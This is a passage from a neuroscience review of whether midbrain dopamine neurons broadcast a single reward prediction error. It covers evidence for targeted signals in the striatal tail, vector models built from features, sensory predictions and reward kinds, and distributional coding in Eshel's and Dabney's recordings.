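Even neurons that responded to the same thing could change their activity in opposite directions. As a mouse moved along the corridor, activity rose in most position-sensitive neurons but fell in others. Responses varied much less once the outcome arrived. Reward affected 77% of the neurons, and most of those were more active when it came than when it didn't.

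This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the locus coeruleus. Dopamine neurons seem to respond most uniformly to reward, while noradrenaline neurons seem to respond most uniformly to arousal.

An algorithm sorted the dopamine neurons into five groups according to what most influenced them in the corridor. All five groups contained neurons that responded to reward. The neurons influenced most by movement lay further to the side and back, and those influenced most by correct choices lay nearer the midline and the front. Dopamine neurons in different places tend to have different targets, so Engelhard and colleagues predict that each target receives information about reward and a few other things. They did not trace where the recorded neurons projected.

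In *Projection-biased dopamine neuron subpopulations coordinate immediate and future-oriented motivation*, Matsumoto and Mizuseki also found a shared reward response among otherwise different cells. They optotagged 115 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of rats and divided them into two types, of 59 and 56 neurons. The two types did not differ detectably in their responses to a large reward.

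The dopamine neurons in Engelhard's mice were specialised, but only modestly. The measured task and behavioural variables explained an average of 26% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Adding the activity it shared with other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51%, so some common influence outside these variables explained about as much as all of them together. Neighbouring neurons responded to the corridor more similarly than distant ones, but the correlation between similarity and distance was only −0.1.

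Different dopamine neurons may also carry different signals, instead of each carrying a mix. Howe and Dombeck (2016) imaged dopamine axons in the striatum and found rapid signals for locomotion and reward in distinct axons. If the two signals travel separately, a target could receive one without the other.

### The tail of the striatum

Dopamine does not signal reward everywhere. Menegas and colleagues (2018) reported that dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum responds to threats such as air puffs and loud sounds rather than to reward, and seems to help mice learn what to avoid. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in the tail also tracks the animal's own actions.

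Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in mice by fibre photometry, which records fluorescence from a whole patch of tissue through an implanted optical fibre. The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and then went to a port on the left or right for water. The correct side depended on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. In the ventral (lower) striatum, dopamine followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse set off towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly changed with the outcome.

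Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that dopamine in the tail signals an action prediction error, which is the action taken minus the extent to which the animal predicted it. If an action counts as 1, a mouse that goes left half the time after a high tone has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time it does so. Once it goes left nine times out of ten, the error is only 0.1. Reward appears nowhere in this calculation. The two kinds of error should therefore change differently over time, and dopamine in the two regions did:

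| What happened | Ventral striatum | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learned the task | Response to the sound grew | Response to the movement shrank |
| It repeated the correct action for the same sound | Larger response to the sound | Smaller response to the movement |
| White noise replaced a familiar sound | Smaller response to the sound | Larger response to the movement |
| The reward was larger or smaller than expected | Changed as RPE would | No significant change |

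Changes in how fast or how sharply the mice turned could not account for the decline in the tail. The signal also affected learning. When Greenstreet and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine release in the tail as mice chose a side, the mice gradually became more likely to choose that side. The stimulation did not immediately affect the choice being made, which suggests that it caused learning rather than movement. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment did not produce this bias.

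An animal that learned only from action prediction errors would not learn to choose correctly, because it would strengthen whatever it happened to do. In simulations, such a learner kept choosing at random, while one that used both kinds of error learned faster than one that used RPE alone. RPE first led it to the right choices, and the action errors then reinforced the choices that it made consistently. Results in mice fit this account. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and had consistent effects only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

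This is strong evidence for a targeted code, since Greenstreet and colleagues measured different dopamine signals where they arrived and showed that these signals had different effects. The evidence that the tail lacks a reward signal calls for more caution. The researchers excluded eight mice because recordings aimed at the tail showed responses to reward. They used microscopy in six of the eight to check that the fibre was outside the tail. They also found reward responses just in front of the tail, so the result depends on where one draws the border. Task events explained only 5.5% of the variation in the tail recordings, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum.

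### What organises the variety?

In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that a dopamine neuron's position is a poor guide to what it signals. They recorded 52 neurons one at a time in mice that had learned that a tone meant reward two seconds later, and labelled each neuron to find its exact location. The 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area responded almost identically to the 25 in the substantia nigra. They also mapped what each neuron responded to most and found no clear zones.

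The neurons' likely targets explained more. Avvisati and colleagues injected a tracer into four parts of the striatum and found that the neurons supplying each part had a characteristic combination of location and proteins. They used this combination to infer where the recorded neurons projected:

- Neurons likely to supply the upper inner striatum did not increase their firing at the reward.
- Those for the upper outer striatum responded to the tone and increased their firing at the reward.
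- Those for the lower outer striatum ignored the tone but fired strongly at the reward.
- Those for the core of the nucleus accumbens fired more after both events, but with a delay, while the mouse was licking.

Recordings from dopamine axons in the four regions largely matched these patterns, but the match between a neuron's target and its signal is loose. When an algorithm grouped the neurons by their responses, one likely target was more common in each group, but the groups also included neurons with other likely targets. Some targets were also represented by few neurons, with only ten for the upper inner striatum.

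Engelhard and colleagues may have found an effect of position because a neuron's position roughly predicts its target. In rats, Matsumoto and Mizuseki found that neurons supplying the inner part of the ventral striatum tend to lie closer to the midline than those supplying the outer part, but the two groups mix in the lateral ventral tegmental area. Such a tendency could show up in a sample of 303 neurons but not in one of 52. The difference between the tasks may also have contributed.

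Dopamine neurons that share a target can differ in which genes they express. Greenstreet and colleagues cite recent work, including a 2023 paper by Azcorra and colleagues, in which neurons expressing *Vglut2* responded to threats and neurons expressing *Anxa1* responded to acceleration. Both kinds project to the tail of the striatum. This could explain why Greenstreet and colleagues found threat and action signals in the same region of the same mice. If so, a neuron's target is not enough to determine what it signals, and a measurement that averages over the region will blend the two signals.

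### Several regions at once

Most of these comparisons involve different animals, tasks or recording sessions. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, avoided that problem by measuring dopamine release simultaneously in four regions of the same seven mice: the upper striatum, the outer nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The mice had learned that a tone predicted water. During the recordings, water sometimes came without the tone or didn't follow it, and an air puff sometimes came alone or in place of the water.

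In the two striatal regions, unexpected water raised dopamine more than expected water did, and dopamine dipped when expected water didn't arrive. In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, expectation made no significant difference to the response to water, and dopamine rose when expected water didn't arrive. An air puff raised dopamine at all four sites, although it made the mice less eager for water on the next trials.

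To explain this, Bouchard and colleagues built on earlier findings that a dopamine response has two parts. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, argued that it begins as a brief reaction to almost any stimulus and then turns into a signal of value. Bouchard and colleagues therefore described dopamine release in region i as

d(i) = w(i) × S + u(i) × R

where S is the physical intensity of the stimulus and R is the RPE. The weight on RPE, u, was larger in the two striatal regions than in the other two. The weight on intensity, w, did not differ significantly between regions. Sensory intensity may thus be the part of the signal that comes closest to a broadcast, though a study of seven mice could easily miss a moderate difference.

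Suppose a drop of water has an intensity term S of 1, and an RPE term R of 1 when the drop is unexpected and 0.2 when it is expected. A region with a weight of 1 on both terms would receive 2 for the unexpected drop and 1.2 for the expected one. A second region with a weight of 1 on intensity but only 0.2 on RPE would receive 1.2 and 1.04, which are barely different. No constant multiplier turns the first region's signal into the second's, as one would if both followed Eshel's formula, so one number is no longer enough to describe what the regions receive.

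Even before any stimulus, dopamine in the two striatal regions tended to rise and fall together, as did dopamine in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, but no other pair of regions was significantly correlated. Reward, and the tone that predicted it, then increased the correlations between several other pairs.

The model relies on some debatable assumptions. Bouchard and colleagues assumed that an air puff is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water. Because the air puff was also the worst outcome, S and R were hard to tell apart, with a correlation of −0.62. When the researchers instead assumed that air puffs carried no RPE, the correlation weakened to −0.30, and the differences between regions remained. Slower dopamine signals in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex could also have hidden dips there.

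Bouchard and colleagues then varied the size of unannounced drops of water from 0.3 to 10 microlitres. Dopamine rose with drop size in all four regions, but less consistently in the amygdala and prefrontal cortex. A larger drop also feels different on the tongue, so the experiment does not isolate reward value from sensory properties, although Bouchard and colleagues treat it as doing so.

### Is it a reward prediction error at all?

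Whether dopamine neurons all send the same signal is a separate question from whether that signal is an RPE. They could all send the same signal without it being an RPE, or each could signal an RPE based on a different part of what the animal senses. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a news feature in The Transmitter, reports that Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues now explain the virtual-maze results in the second way.

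In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats first learned that one neutral cue predicted another, before either had anything to do with reward. Dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens and the upper inner striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. Since both regions behaved this way, the result is consistent with a broadcast, but it suggests that dopamine prediction errors are not only about reward.

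Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues (2022) proposed a more radical alternative. On the RPE account, an animal looks forward from a cue to the reward that may follow. Namboodiri objects that the original model would have to track the time since every cue that might later matter, which he considers impossible for an animal. In his group's model, the animal looks back from a reward to find what might have caused it, and dopamine marks events important enough to trace back to their causes. Looking forward and looking back can give different probabilities. If a light comes before every drop of juice but juice follows only half the lights, the chance that juice follows a light is 50%, while the chance that a light came before the juice is 100%.

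In 11 experiments, the backward-looking model predicted dopamine release better than the classic RPE model did. For example, when mice repeatedly received sugar without warning, the classic model predicted that the dopamine response would shrink, but it grew. Joseph Paton replies that his group ran the same tests and could explain most of the data with other RPE models, although those results were unpublished when The Transmitter reported them. He thinks Namboodiri's group refuted one version of the theory rather than the whole class. Namboodiri accepts the point but asks why each experiment should need a different version. The objection is serious because a theory whose inputs can always be adjusted to fit the data rules out very little.

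Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman challenge the RPE account in a different way. In *The timing of action determines reward prediction signals* (2018), they recorded dopamine neurons while untrained mice learned that a cue predicted reward. Activity was the sum of a response to the cue and a response to starting to move, and both depended on how much reward the mouse expected. In 2023, their group proposed that animals learn what to do directly, without first learning what each situation is worth, and that dopamine sets how fast they learn. The learning rate should be high at first and fall as performance improves, because large corrections would overshoot once performance is good. This would explain why dopamine neurons often still respond to reward after training, even though a perfectly predicted reward should produce no RPE.

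That leftover response is weaker evidence than it seems, because most rewards are not perfectly predictable. When Eshel's mice had a 90% chance of water, the formula 1 − p, where p is the probability of reward, predicts a tenth of the full response, and the neurons showed about a fifth. Avvisati's results are harder to explain this way. The reward always came two seconds after the tone began, yet dopamine axons in the outer striatum responded strongly, while those in the inner upper striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens hardly responded. RPE may therefore describe dopamine signals well in some target areas and badly in others. Paton likewise thinks direct learning of actions could operate in some parts of the brain while RPE drives learning in the striatum.

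Experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons show that dopamine can drive learning, but they don't easily settle what it signals. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice alone and another before juice combined with optogenetic stimulation of dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the second picture, and their dopamine neurons began to respond to it more strongly. The extra dopamine may have acted as a positive RPE, as if the juice had been better than expected. But if it instead raised the learning rate, the monkeys would have learned faster from the same juice, which could also explain a preference that emerged over so few repetitions.

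## Could the variety be a vector of prediction errors?

In Engelhard's virtual maze, dopamine neurons differed in what they responded to in the corridor, but they responded to reward in much the same way. According to The Transmitter, Nathaniel Daw first advised Engelhard to fit these confusing data to the ordinary RPE model. Their explanation keeps the RPE but splits it into the components of a vector, with each neuron signaling one component.

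There is more than one way to split it. A TD error compares a prediction with what happens next, so for component i it is

δᵢ(t) = cᵢ(t) + γVᵢ(t+1) − Vᵢ(t)

where Vᵢ predicts the discounted future sum of some signal cᵢ. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, call this signal the cumulant. If the cumulant is reward, Vᵢ is ordinary value. If it is something else, such as the appearance of a light, Vᵢ is a general value function. Components can therefore differ in what they predict, or in the information they predict it from. In one proposal, all the components predict the same reward from different features of the situation. In another, each component predicts a different sensory event, and in a third, each predicts a different kind of reward, such as food or water.

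### One reward, many features

Lee, Engelhard, Witten and Daw posted the first of these models in 2022 and published it in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. It describes a situation as a list of features φ, such as how far the mouse has come and how clearly the towers favour one side. The estimate of value is a weighted sum of them:

V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In the classic account, the brain adds up this sum before it reaches the dopamine neurons, so they all receive the same total. But the connections from the cortex to the striatum, and from there to the midbrain, keep a rough spatial order. A dopamine neuron probably gets more input about some features than others. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that neuron i computes

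δᵢ(t) = r(t)/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(t+1) − φᵢ(t)]

where N is the number of channels. Each channel gets an equal share of the reward, plus the change in its own feature's contribution to value.

Suppose there are only two channels, one for position and one for evidence from the towers, and let γ be 1. Position contributes 0.3 to value and evidence contributes 0.2. The mouse then runs on and sees a tower on the side that has had fewer so far. Position's contribution rises to 0.5, because the end is closer, and that of evidence falls to 0.1. At the end of the trial the mouse gets a reward of 1 or nothing, and both contributions return to 0. The errors are:

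| | Position channel | Evidence channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on and seeing the tower | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| No reward | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The last column is the ordinary RPE. Total value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the outcome is then either 0.4 better or 0.6 worse than expected. In the corridor, the two channels change in opposite directions. At the outcome, both are 0.5 higher with a reward than without one. The model therefore needs only one equation to make the channels differ in the corridor and respond equally to reward.

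Whether dopamine is a broadcast depends mostly on what happens to the channels after they leave the midbrain. Dopamine axons branch widely and dopamine diffuses after release, so in the basic model the channels mix completely on the way back to the striatum. Every synapse there receives the sum in the last column, and learning proceeds exactly as in ordinary TD learning. If the basic model is right, an experimenter could record a vector from the cell bodies even though their targets receive only a scalar.

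### Testing the feature model

Lee and colleagues trained an artificial network on video frames from a shortened version of the maze to find out what features a learner might use. After about 130,000 trials, the network chose the correct side at least 80% of the time. They treated the 64 units in its last shared layer as features and calculated a prediction error for each. These errors varied with position, viewing angle and towers, much as the neurons' activity did.

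That resemblance is weak support, because the model allows any features and could therefore reproduce almost any mixture of responses. A better test uses a prediction that holds whatever the features are. A neuron that merely detects towers on the right should respond to all of them alike, but if its response is part of an RPE, it should also depend on what the tower implies about reward. Another tower on the right makes a reward more likely when most towers so far have been on the right, because it confirms the mouse's evidence, and less likely when most have been on the left, because it contradicts that evidence.

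Lee and colleagues reanalysed Engelhard's recordings and found that the neurons selective for towers responded much more strongly to confirming towers than to disconfirming ones. A purely sensory response can't explain this difference. A scalar RPE could, but it would not explain why nearly all of these neurons preferred towers on the side opposite their half of the brain. The feature model explains both findings. However, the stronger response to confirming towers is an average across neurons, so some of them may still have been purely sensory.

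Dopamine axons mostly stay in their own half of the brain, which also limits how completely the channels can mix. Even if the channels mixed perfectly within each half, the two halves would receive different signals.

The model also predicts that expectation affects the neurons unequally. In the example, expectation cancels the position channel's whole share of the reward but only a fifth of the evidence channel's. In the recordings, neurons on average responded more to a reward after a difficult trial, when the mouse had less reason to expect it, but the size and even the direction of this effect varied widely between neurons. Some of that variation could be noise. In Eshel's neurons, by contrast, responses differed in strength, but expectation changed them by similar proportions. Perhaps this is because a single odour provided the same feature to all of Eshel's neurons, while the maze provided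 many features. Recording the same neurons in a simple task and a complex one would test this.

A stranger prediction is that the errors will reflect the wallpaper, even though it had nothing to do with reward. The pattern on the corridor walls repeated every 43 cm, and the network's errors contained the same repetition. Training a network only to choose well puts little pressure on it to remove every irrelevant detail from its features, because the effects of those details roughly cancel when the errors are summed. Lee and colleagues could not test this prediction in the mice because the recordings did not include a run with a fixed viewing angle and no towers.

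The model does not explain why some dopamine neurons or regions respond to reward much more than others do. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that dopamine in the upper inner striatum seems to signal the direction of a movement itself, whereas their equation requires the signal to depend on reward too. Their published version extends the approach to responses to actions in the substantia nigra.

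### Keeping the channels apart

A variant of the model drops the assumption of complete mixing, so that different striatal regions receive errors based on different features. If sights and sounds had entirely separate errors, for example, a light that already predicts food could not block learning about an added sound. Whether one cue blocks learning about another is therefore evidence of whether the two share an error.

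*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such separation. Mice learned to turn a wheel to centre a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen. Before training, the researchers showed them each pattern 25 times, with no reward and no way to turn the wheel. Dopamine axons in the upper inner striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side, and more strongly at higher contrast. Axons in the upper outer striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens did not.

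Mice with stronger early responses to patterns on one side later became more sensitive to patterns on that side, but not on the other. Briefly stimulating the axons whenever a pattern appeared on the side opposite them also improved performance on that side. The improvement grew over early training, which suggests that the signal helps learning.

This partly fits the feature model, because the upper inner striatum receives visual input and could pass it to the dopamine neurons that project back to it. But the responses appeared before any reward could have given the patterns a learned weight w. Either the brain starts with some weights already in place, or the signal comes from elsewhere. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes visual input, as a possible source.

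### Predicting what will happen, not just how good it will be

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018) changed the cumulant to 1 when a particular sensory feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Each component of their model predicts how often its feature will occur, with later occurrences counted for less. The model builds on the successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow the current one. Carvalho and colleagues explain that storing this becomes impractical when there are many situations. Successor features solve the problem by predicting features that many situations share.

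If ψⱼ is the predicted future amount of feature j, and Uⱼ is how rewarding that feature is, then

V = ψ₁U₁ + ψ₂U₂ + …

If an animal has learned that a tone predicts chocolate and chocolate then makes it ill, it can lower the tone's value immediately by changing the U for chocolate. An ordinary TD learner would lower it only after hearing the tone again and finding the chocolate disappointing. The new theory includes the old one, because if reward is one of the features, its prediction error is the ordinary RPE.

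The most direct test is to change what a reward is without changing how good it is. The preprint *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this test in rats that liked chocolate and vanilla milk equally. In rats without brain damage, the researchers recorded 46 probable dopamine neurons that responded to reward. These neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived and when the flavour changed unexpectedly. Both effects faded as the rats learned what to expect.

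In this theory, the average response to a new flavour depends on how strongly firing reflects negative errors compared with positive ones, as well as on the sensory predictions. Suppose a rat expects one unit of chocolate and gets one unit of vanilla. The errors are −1 for chocolate and +1 for vanilla. If both counted equally, they would add up to 0 and average firing wouldn't change. Gardner and colleagues scaled negative errors down to a quarter of their size, partly because dopamine neurons have less room to reduce their firing than to increase it. If firing follows this rule, the total is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, so average firing rises.

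Such a rise also doesn't indicate which flavour arrived, and a learner needs that information to correct the right prediction. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of dopamine neurons do carry it. This doesn't establish whether the information is preserved when the signal reaches the neurons' targets.

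Takahashi and colleagues also damaged one of two areas thought to supply the predictions. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, stopped dopamine neurons from responding to a change in either flavour or amount. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept their response to the milk high after a change of flavour, as if they were still registering an error. Errors about amount did not persist in the same way. The two kinds of prediction therefore seem to depend on partly different inputs, even though the errors appear in the same neurons.

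### Neutral cues

A change of flavour still involves a reward, so a theory with prediction errors for several properties of rewards might explain the response to it. Costa and colleagues ran an experiment without rewards. In the first phase, cue A always came before cue B, and C before D. Dopamine responses to all four cues declined, as they would if the cues were only losing their novelty. But responses to the predicted cues, B and D, fell faster and further.

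Tests in two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers reversed the order in five rats, so that B came before A, the dopamine response to B returned immediately. In six others they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D still came second, but dopamine rose because each followed the wrong cue. The rise took up to three seconds to develop, and Costa and colleagues suspect the rats needed that time to tell the two cues apart.

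Costa and colleagues consider these results a problem for models that only split reward prediction into "threads", "bases" or "channels". In the feature model, a cue with no connection to reward should have a weight of zero and produce no error. Two findings count against the possible reply that rats give any new sound some value because it might turn out to matter. Neutral cues trained in this way do not reward behaviour when rats can work to produce them. The responses to A and C also shrank with training, whereas they should have grown if the cues had intrinsic value, as responses to a cue for food do.

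In the later phases, after B had come to predict food, undamaged rats checked the food port more during A than during C, so they had apparently linked A to food through B. But dopamine in the two recorded regions responded about equally to A and C. Such recordings also combine the signals from many axons, so they show that the total contains sensory errors, but not that different axons carry different ones.

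Intervention experiments are stronger evidence that dopamine matters for this kind of learning. Gardner and colleagues cite one in which silencing dopamine neurons when the flavour changed prevented the learning that such a change normally allows. In another, rats already knew that cue A predicted a neutral cue X, which should have stopped them from linking an added cue C to X. Activating dopamine neurons when X appeared led them to learn the link anyway.

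This second experiment also exposed a weakness in the theory. After the rats had learned that X predicted food, the experimenters made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, and the rats responded less to C. The basic model doesn't predict this, because C was linked to X before X was linked to food, so C never came to predict food directly. Gardner and colleagues can account for this by assuming that the brain replays X while the rat is learning that the food is bad. If so, the effect should be weaker when the test follows immediately and leaves little time for replay. If the delay made no difference, the result would favour the view that the rats work out the consequences from a full model of their world.

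### Food, water and changing needs

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a smaller vector, with one component for each biologically important kind of reward. The learner keeps a separate value Vᵢ for each kind and corrects it with a separate prediction error, whose cumulant is rᵢ, the amount of that reward received.

When it has to choose, it weights these values by its current needs mᵢ:

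V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose an animal has learned about two places. The first has a food value of 1 and a water value of 4, and the second has a food value of 3 and a water value of 1. The animal's needs then change:

| Need for food | Need for water | Value of first place | Value of second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |

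When hungry, the animal goes to the second place. Once thirsty, it goes straight to the first, although its stored values haven't changed. An ordinary TD learner trained while hungry would have stored only 1.8 and 3.2, so it would keep preferring the second place until it had drunk at the first while thirsty.

Real animals can make such switches at once. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar and another unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats a severe need for salt, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Reward Bases explains this if the rats had already learned how much salt to expect and only had to change the weight given to salt.

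Successor features could also explain it, since the lever predicts the taste of salt and only the value of that taste has to change. The two explanations differ in how much the learner must store. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, Reward Bases stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, while a successor representation stored 36 × 36 = 1,296. Both adapted about equally well when the valuable object changed. But storing less makes Reward Bases less flexible, because a learner with components for only food and water cannot revalue anything else.

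Need seems to affect the errors as well as the choice. In rats, an unexpectedly large amount of food raised dopamine only when they were hungry, so Millidge and colleagues also consider a version in which the signal is mᵢδᵢ. This slows learning about rewards that the animal does not need. But the scaling can't reach zero, or the rats would have learned nothing about the salt before they needed it.

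### Do separate neurons signal food and water?

In the simplest version of Reward Bases, each dopamine neuron signals the error for one kind of reward. In the mixed version, neuron k signals a blend:

aₖ × m(food) × δ(food) + bₖ × m(water) × δ(water)

If dopamine neurons signalled a single error in total value, they could differ in overall strength, but the ratio of a to b would be the same in all of them.

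Millidge and colleagues looked for differences in older recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Pictures indicated how much juice or banana the monkey would get. Value affected all the neurons in the same direction, but in seven of them the strength of the effect also depended on the kind of reward. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a result as extreme. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for a large piece of banana, the monkey's second favourite reward. Most neurons responded to some blend of the two rewards, which favours the mixed version.

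Since these were responses to pictures and not to the rewards themselves, they don't distinguish Reward Bases from the feature model. The feature model also allows neurons to prefer juice pictures if "juice is coming" is one of the features that describe the situation. The two models predict different responses when an unexpected reward arrives.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, studied how dopamine neurons respond to rewards after mice have swallowed them. Thirsty mice drank for five minutes, and 22% of the recorded neurons responded as the mice licked. About ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone, 39% became active as the water entered the blood. Liquid food delivered straight to the stomach activated 10% of neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. A neuron's response to water did not predict its response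 to food.

The signals also differed across the areas that receive dopamine. While food was in the gut, dopamine rose in only one of the seven recorded sites, the amygdala. Water in the gut raised dopamine in several areas, but not in the nucleus accumbens. These signals contribute to learning. Mice came to prefer a fluid that rehydrated them, but not when the dopamine neurons were silenced after drinking.

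This is good evidence for a targeted code, but not yet for a vector of prediction errors. If the slow signals are errors, they should shrink when the animal knows how hydrating a drink will be. Until someone shows that they do, they could equally be the raw rewards rᵢ from which another part of the brain calculates errors.

Responses to cues overlap much more. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to recognise one tone for food and another for water (*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, a preprint from several of the same researchers). In thirsty mice, 62% of 69 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, as did 72% of 84 in hungry mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other. Food deprivation and artificial activation of neurons that cause hunger both amplified the response to the food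 tone but not the water tone.

These results argue against separate food and water neurons, at least for cues. They fit the mixed version of Reward Bases, in which hunger increases only the food part of each neuron's response, but they also fit a scalar error, because a brain that weighted food and water by need before computing a single error would produce the same pattern. The correlation between the two responses accounted for only 25 to 30% of the variation, and the rest could reflect noise or neurons that blend food and water in different proportions. Mamaligas and colleagues could not reliably follow individual neurons from a day when the animals were hungry to one when they were thirsty, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

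### What happens at the reward

The three proposals make different predictions about the moment when a reward arrives, and different results would count against each:

| Proposal | What a neuron should do at the reward | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the situation | Add the same amount for any reward of equal value, while expectation subtracts different amounts in different neurons | Neurons within one small area that reliably prefer one kind of reward, at equal value and equally unexpected |
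| Sensory predictions | Respond when the flavour is unexpected, even if the value is not | Normal learning about neutral cues when dopamine neurons can't signal errors |
| Kinds of reward | Respond according to the kind of reward and the current need for it | Responses to food and water that depend only on their combined value, in every neuron |

Takahashi's experiment, which changed the flavour of rats' milk, favours sensory predictions. Equally liked chocolate and vanilla milk should satisfy similar needs, so Reward Bases predicts little response, and the feature model has no extra reward to share out. Either theory could be extended, for example by treating flavours as separate kinds of reward, but each extension makes the theory harder to refute. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) think that a suitably broadened idea of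 prediction error can resolve many of the conflicts. Dudhabhate and Costa are less sure, and expect the field either to improve the TD framework significantly or to abandon it.

The proposals also differ in what the targets must receive. The basic feature model works with a complete broadcast. Sensory predictions and Reward Bases need at least some separation, because a surprise about water should not change an estimate of food. Partial separation was enough in a simulation by Millidge and colleagues, where dopamine neurons carried blended errors and connected to striatal neurons at random. The network still learned the correct values for juice and banana. Different striatal neurons received different blends, which would not happen in a complete broadcast.

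## Do dopamine neurons encode the whole range of possible rewards?

Even if dopamine neurons all predicted the same reward from the same information, some might react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Distributional reinforcement learning uses such differences to learn the whole spread of possible future rewards, not only their mean. It can therefore tell a guaranteed reward of 5 from an even gamble between 0 and 10, which ordinary value learning treats as equal.

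### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

Ordinary TD learning applies one learning rate to every error. Suppose instead that a learner uses the rate α⁺ when a reward exceeds its estimate V, and α⁻ when the reward falls short. A cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal odds. The estimate stops drifting when the average upward step equals the average downward step:

½ × α⁺ × (10 − V) = ½ × α⁻ × V

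which gives

V = 10 × α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

The fraction is the positive rate's share of the two rates, written τ. If α⁺ is 0.4 and α⁻ is 0.1, τ is 0.8 and the estimate settles at 8. There, each win raises it by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and each loss lowers it by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Learners with other shares settle elsewhere:

| Share τ | Estimate for the gamble | Estimate for a certain 5 | Error if the gamble unexpectedly pays 6 |
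|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (pessimistic) | 2 | 5 | +4 |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| 0.8 (optimistic) | 8 | 5 | −2 |

The same reward can be higher than one learner predicted and lower than another predicted. The learners' predictions differ only when the reward is uncertain, so the size of the difference measures the risk.

The resting point is called the τ-expectile of the rewards. It is the value V at which τ times the average amount by which rewards exceed V equals (1 − τ) times the average amount by which they fall short of it. Both averages include every reward, so a reward below V counts as zero in the first and a reward above V counts as zero in the second. When τ is 0.5, the τ-expectile is the mean.

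If a learner moves its estimate up or down by fixed steps, whatever the size of the error, the estimate settles at a quantile instead. A fraction τ of the rewards lie below this value, so a τ of 0.5 gives the median. If the upward step is three times the downward one, τ is 0.75 and the estimate settles at the upper quartile. In the gamble, a τ of 0.8 gives a quantile of 10, because the estimate keeps rising until no reward exceeds it. A full set of either expectiles or quantiles determines the whole distribution.

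When rewards are several steps away, each learner compares its estimate with a prediction drawn at random from the whole set. If an optimistic learner used only its own next prediction, its optimism would compound at every step.

### Eshel's recordings again

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, borrowed this idea from machine learning and tested it on the recordings in which Eshel had found such uniform responses. They estimated a reversal point for each of the 40 neurons recorded in five mice during the task with varied drop sizes. The reversal point is the drop size at which a neuron's response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. If every neuron compared rewards with the same mean, the reversal points would differ only because of noise.

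The neurons' reversal points ranged from between the two smallest drops to between the two largest. Reversal points measured in a random half of the trials correlated with those in the other half at 0.58. A 5-microlitre drop significantly raised firing in 13 neurons and lowered it in 10. Among 16 neurons from a single mouse, it significantly raised firing in 6 and lowered it in 5, so differences between animals can't explain the spread.

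In Eshel's other task, each odour signalled a different chance of water. If all the neurons predicted the mean, the response to the 50% odour should fall at the same relative point between the 10% and 90% responses in every neuron. That response was significantly more optimistic than average (closer to the 90% response) in 10 of the 31 neurons and significantly more pessimistic in 9. Dabney and colleagues expected about 3 such neurons by chance.

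Four neurons recorded simultaneously in one mouse differed in optimism, and a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that neurons differed only because the mice expected more water on some days, a concern because most of the neurons came from separate sessions.

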